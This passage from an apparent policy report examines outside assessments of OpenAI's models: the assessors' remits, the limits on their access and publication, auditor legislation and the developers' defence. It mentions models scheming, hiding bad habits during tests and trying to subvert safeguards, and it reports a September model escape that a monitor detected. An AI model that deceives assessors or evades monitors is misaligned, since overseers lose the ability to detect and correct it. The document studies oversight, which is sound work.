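| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
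| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's plan is the most interesting because it would test four of the developer's claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

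These claims depend on one another. A record without alarms is stronger evidence when the monitors are more likely to catch a model that tries to subvert its safeguards. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would try. If the monitors would catch 90 per cent of such models and they raise no alarm, her estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. If they would catch only 20 per cent, it should fall only to about 8 per cent.

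Apollo Research has argued that testing a finished model isn't enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It wants outsiders to also examine earlier versions of the model, the scores used in training and how the developer responded to warning signs. This partly addresses the problem of models recognising tests, because a finished model may hide a bad habit during a test but can't alter the training scores that taught it the habit.

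#### What the assessors can't see

Critics thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She explains that conversations matter because employees tell an evaluator what she is missing. The same problem arose at the FAA, where the people who knew about the ten-second simulator test never mentioned it.

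Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but most of the terms the article criticizes are publicly documented.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the publication rules from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. It can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

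A reader would therefore know that something was missing from the report, but not what. How bad this is depends on the burden of proof. If OpenAI needed a favourable report before it could train or release a model, a gap would count against OpenAI. But a gap causes OpenAI only some embarrassment, because it presents the assessments as a way to give the public a clearer view, which is much less than the veto Koopman wants.

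Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. They had worked closely with METR on its report about Hugging Face, and they think the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised. The stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi takes no side on whether the dismissals were justified, but points out that they could make the remaining staff nervous about talking to an assessor, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right.

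Another, less obvious risk is that assessors lose their independence. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with all these assessors. An assessor who hopes for more access may risk losing it by writing a harsh report. Goodfire seems closest to an ordinary contractor. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

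The assessors have taken some precautions. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from its evaluation of that developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. These measures address a person's shares or next job more than an organisation's wish to be invited back. Several people from Transluce and METR had signed the open letter in September, so they know that the access they are accepting is limited. They may reasonably think that accepting it is the only way to get more.

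#### Rules for AI auditors

California's legislature has passed two bills on independent checks of AI. OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, when they were on their way to the governor, and Lehane (2026) describes them for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability.

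The two bills Lehane discusses address who may call themselves an auditor, which matters because the trade has no settled standards. He doesn't mention either bill requiring developers to give auditors access to leading models, although he wants Congress to require independent assessment nationally. Without a right to that access, even a qualified auditor can check only what the developer chooses to show.

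### The developers' case

The developers can reasonably reply that only they have the models, the training records and the people who understand them, and that some of their most sensitive material would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

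The outside review of the Hugging Face incident shows that expertise is a difficulty. According to Mother Jones, three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, admitted that they lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together. Some of this difficulty surely came from a shortage of time, which OpenAI could have fixed, but the rest may be a problem that nobody inside or outside the company has solved.

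Developers can also point to cases where they acted on bad news. OpenAI's own monitor detected the September escape, and the company stopped its most important training because of it, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and says the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. A company's decision to delay its own product usually deserves more weight than its assurances, just as an engineer's doubts deserve more weight than hers. These decisions are good evidence that safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic can change what the companies do.

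They are weaker evidence about the models the companies did release. Outsiders don't know how close those models came to being held back, or how far GPT-6.1 Astra was from meeting OpenAI's standards. And the argument from access is partly circular, because the developers decide how much access anyone else gets.

OpenAI's latest proposal has the same difficulty. In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman suggested that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed threshold of ability. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the model does. They would judge where a model stands partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models.

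InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The post also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. Because the published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, nobody outside the company can verify them.
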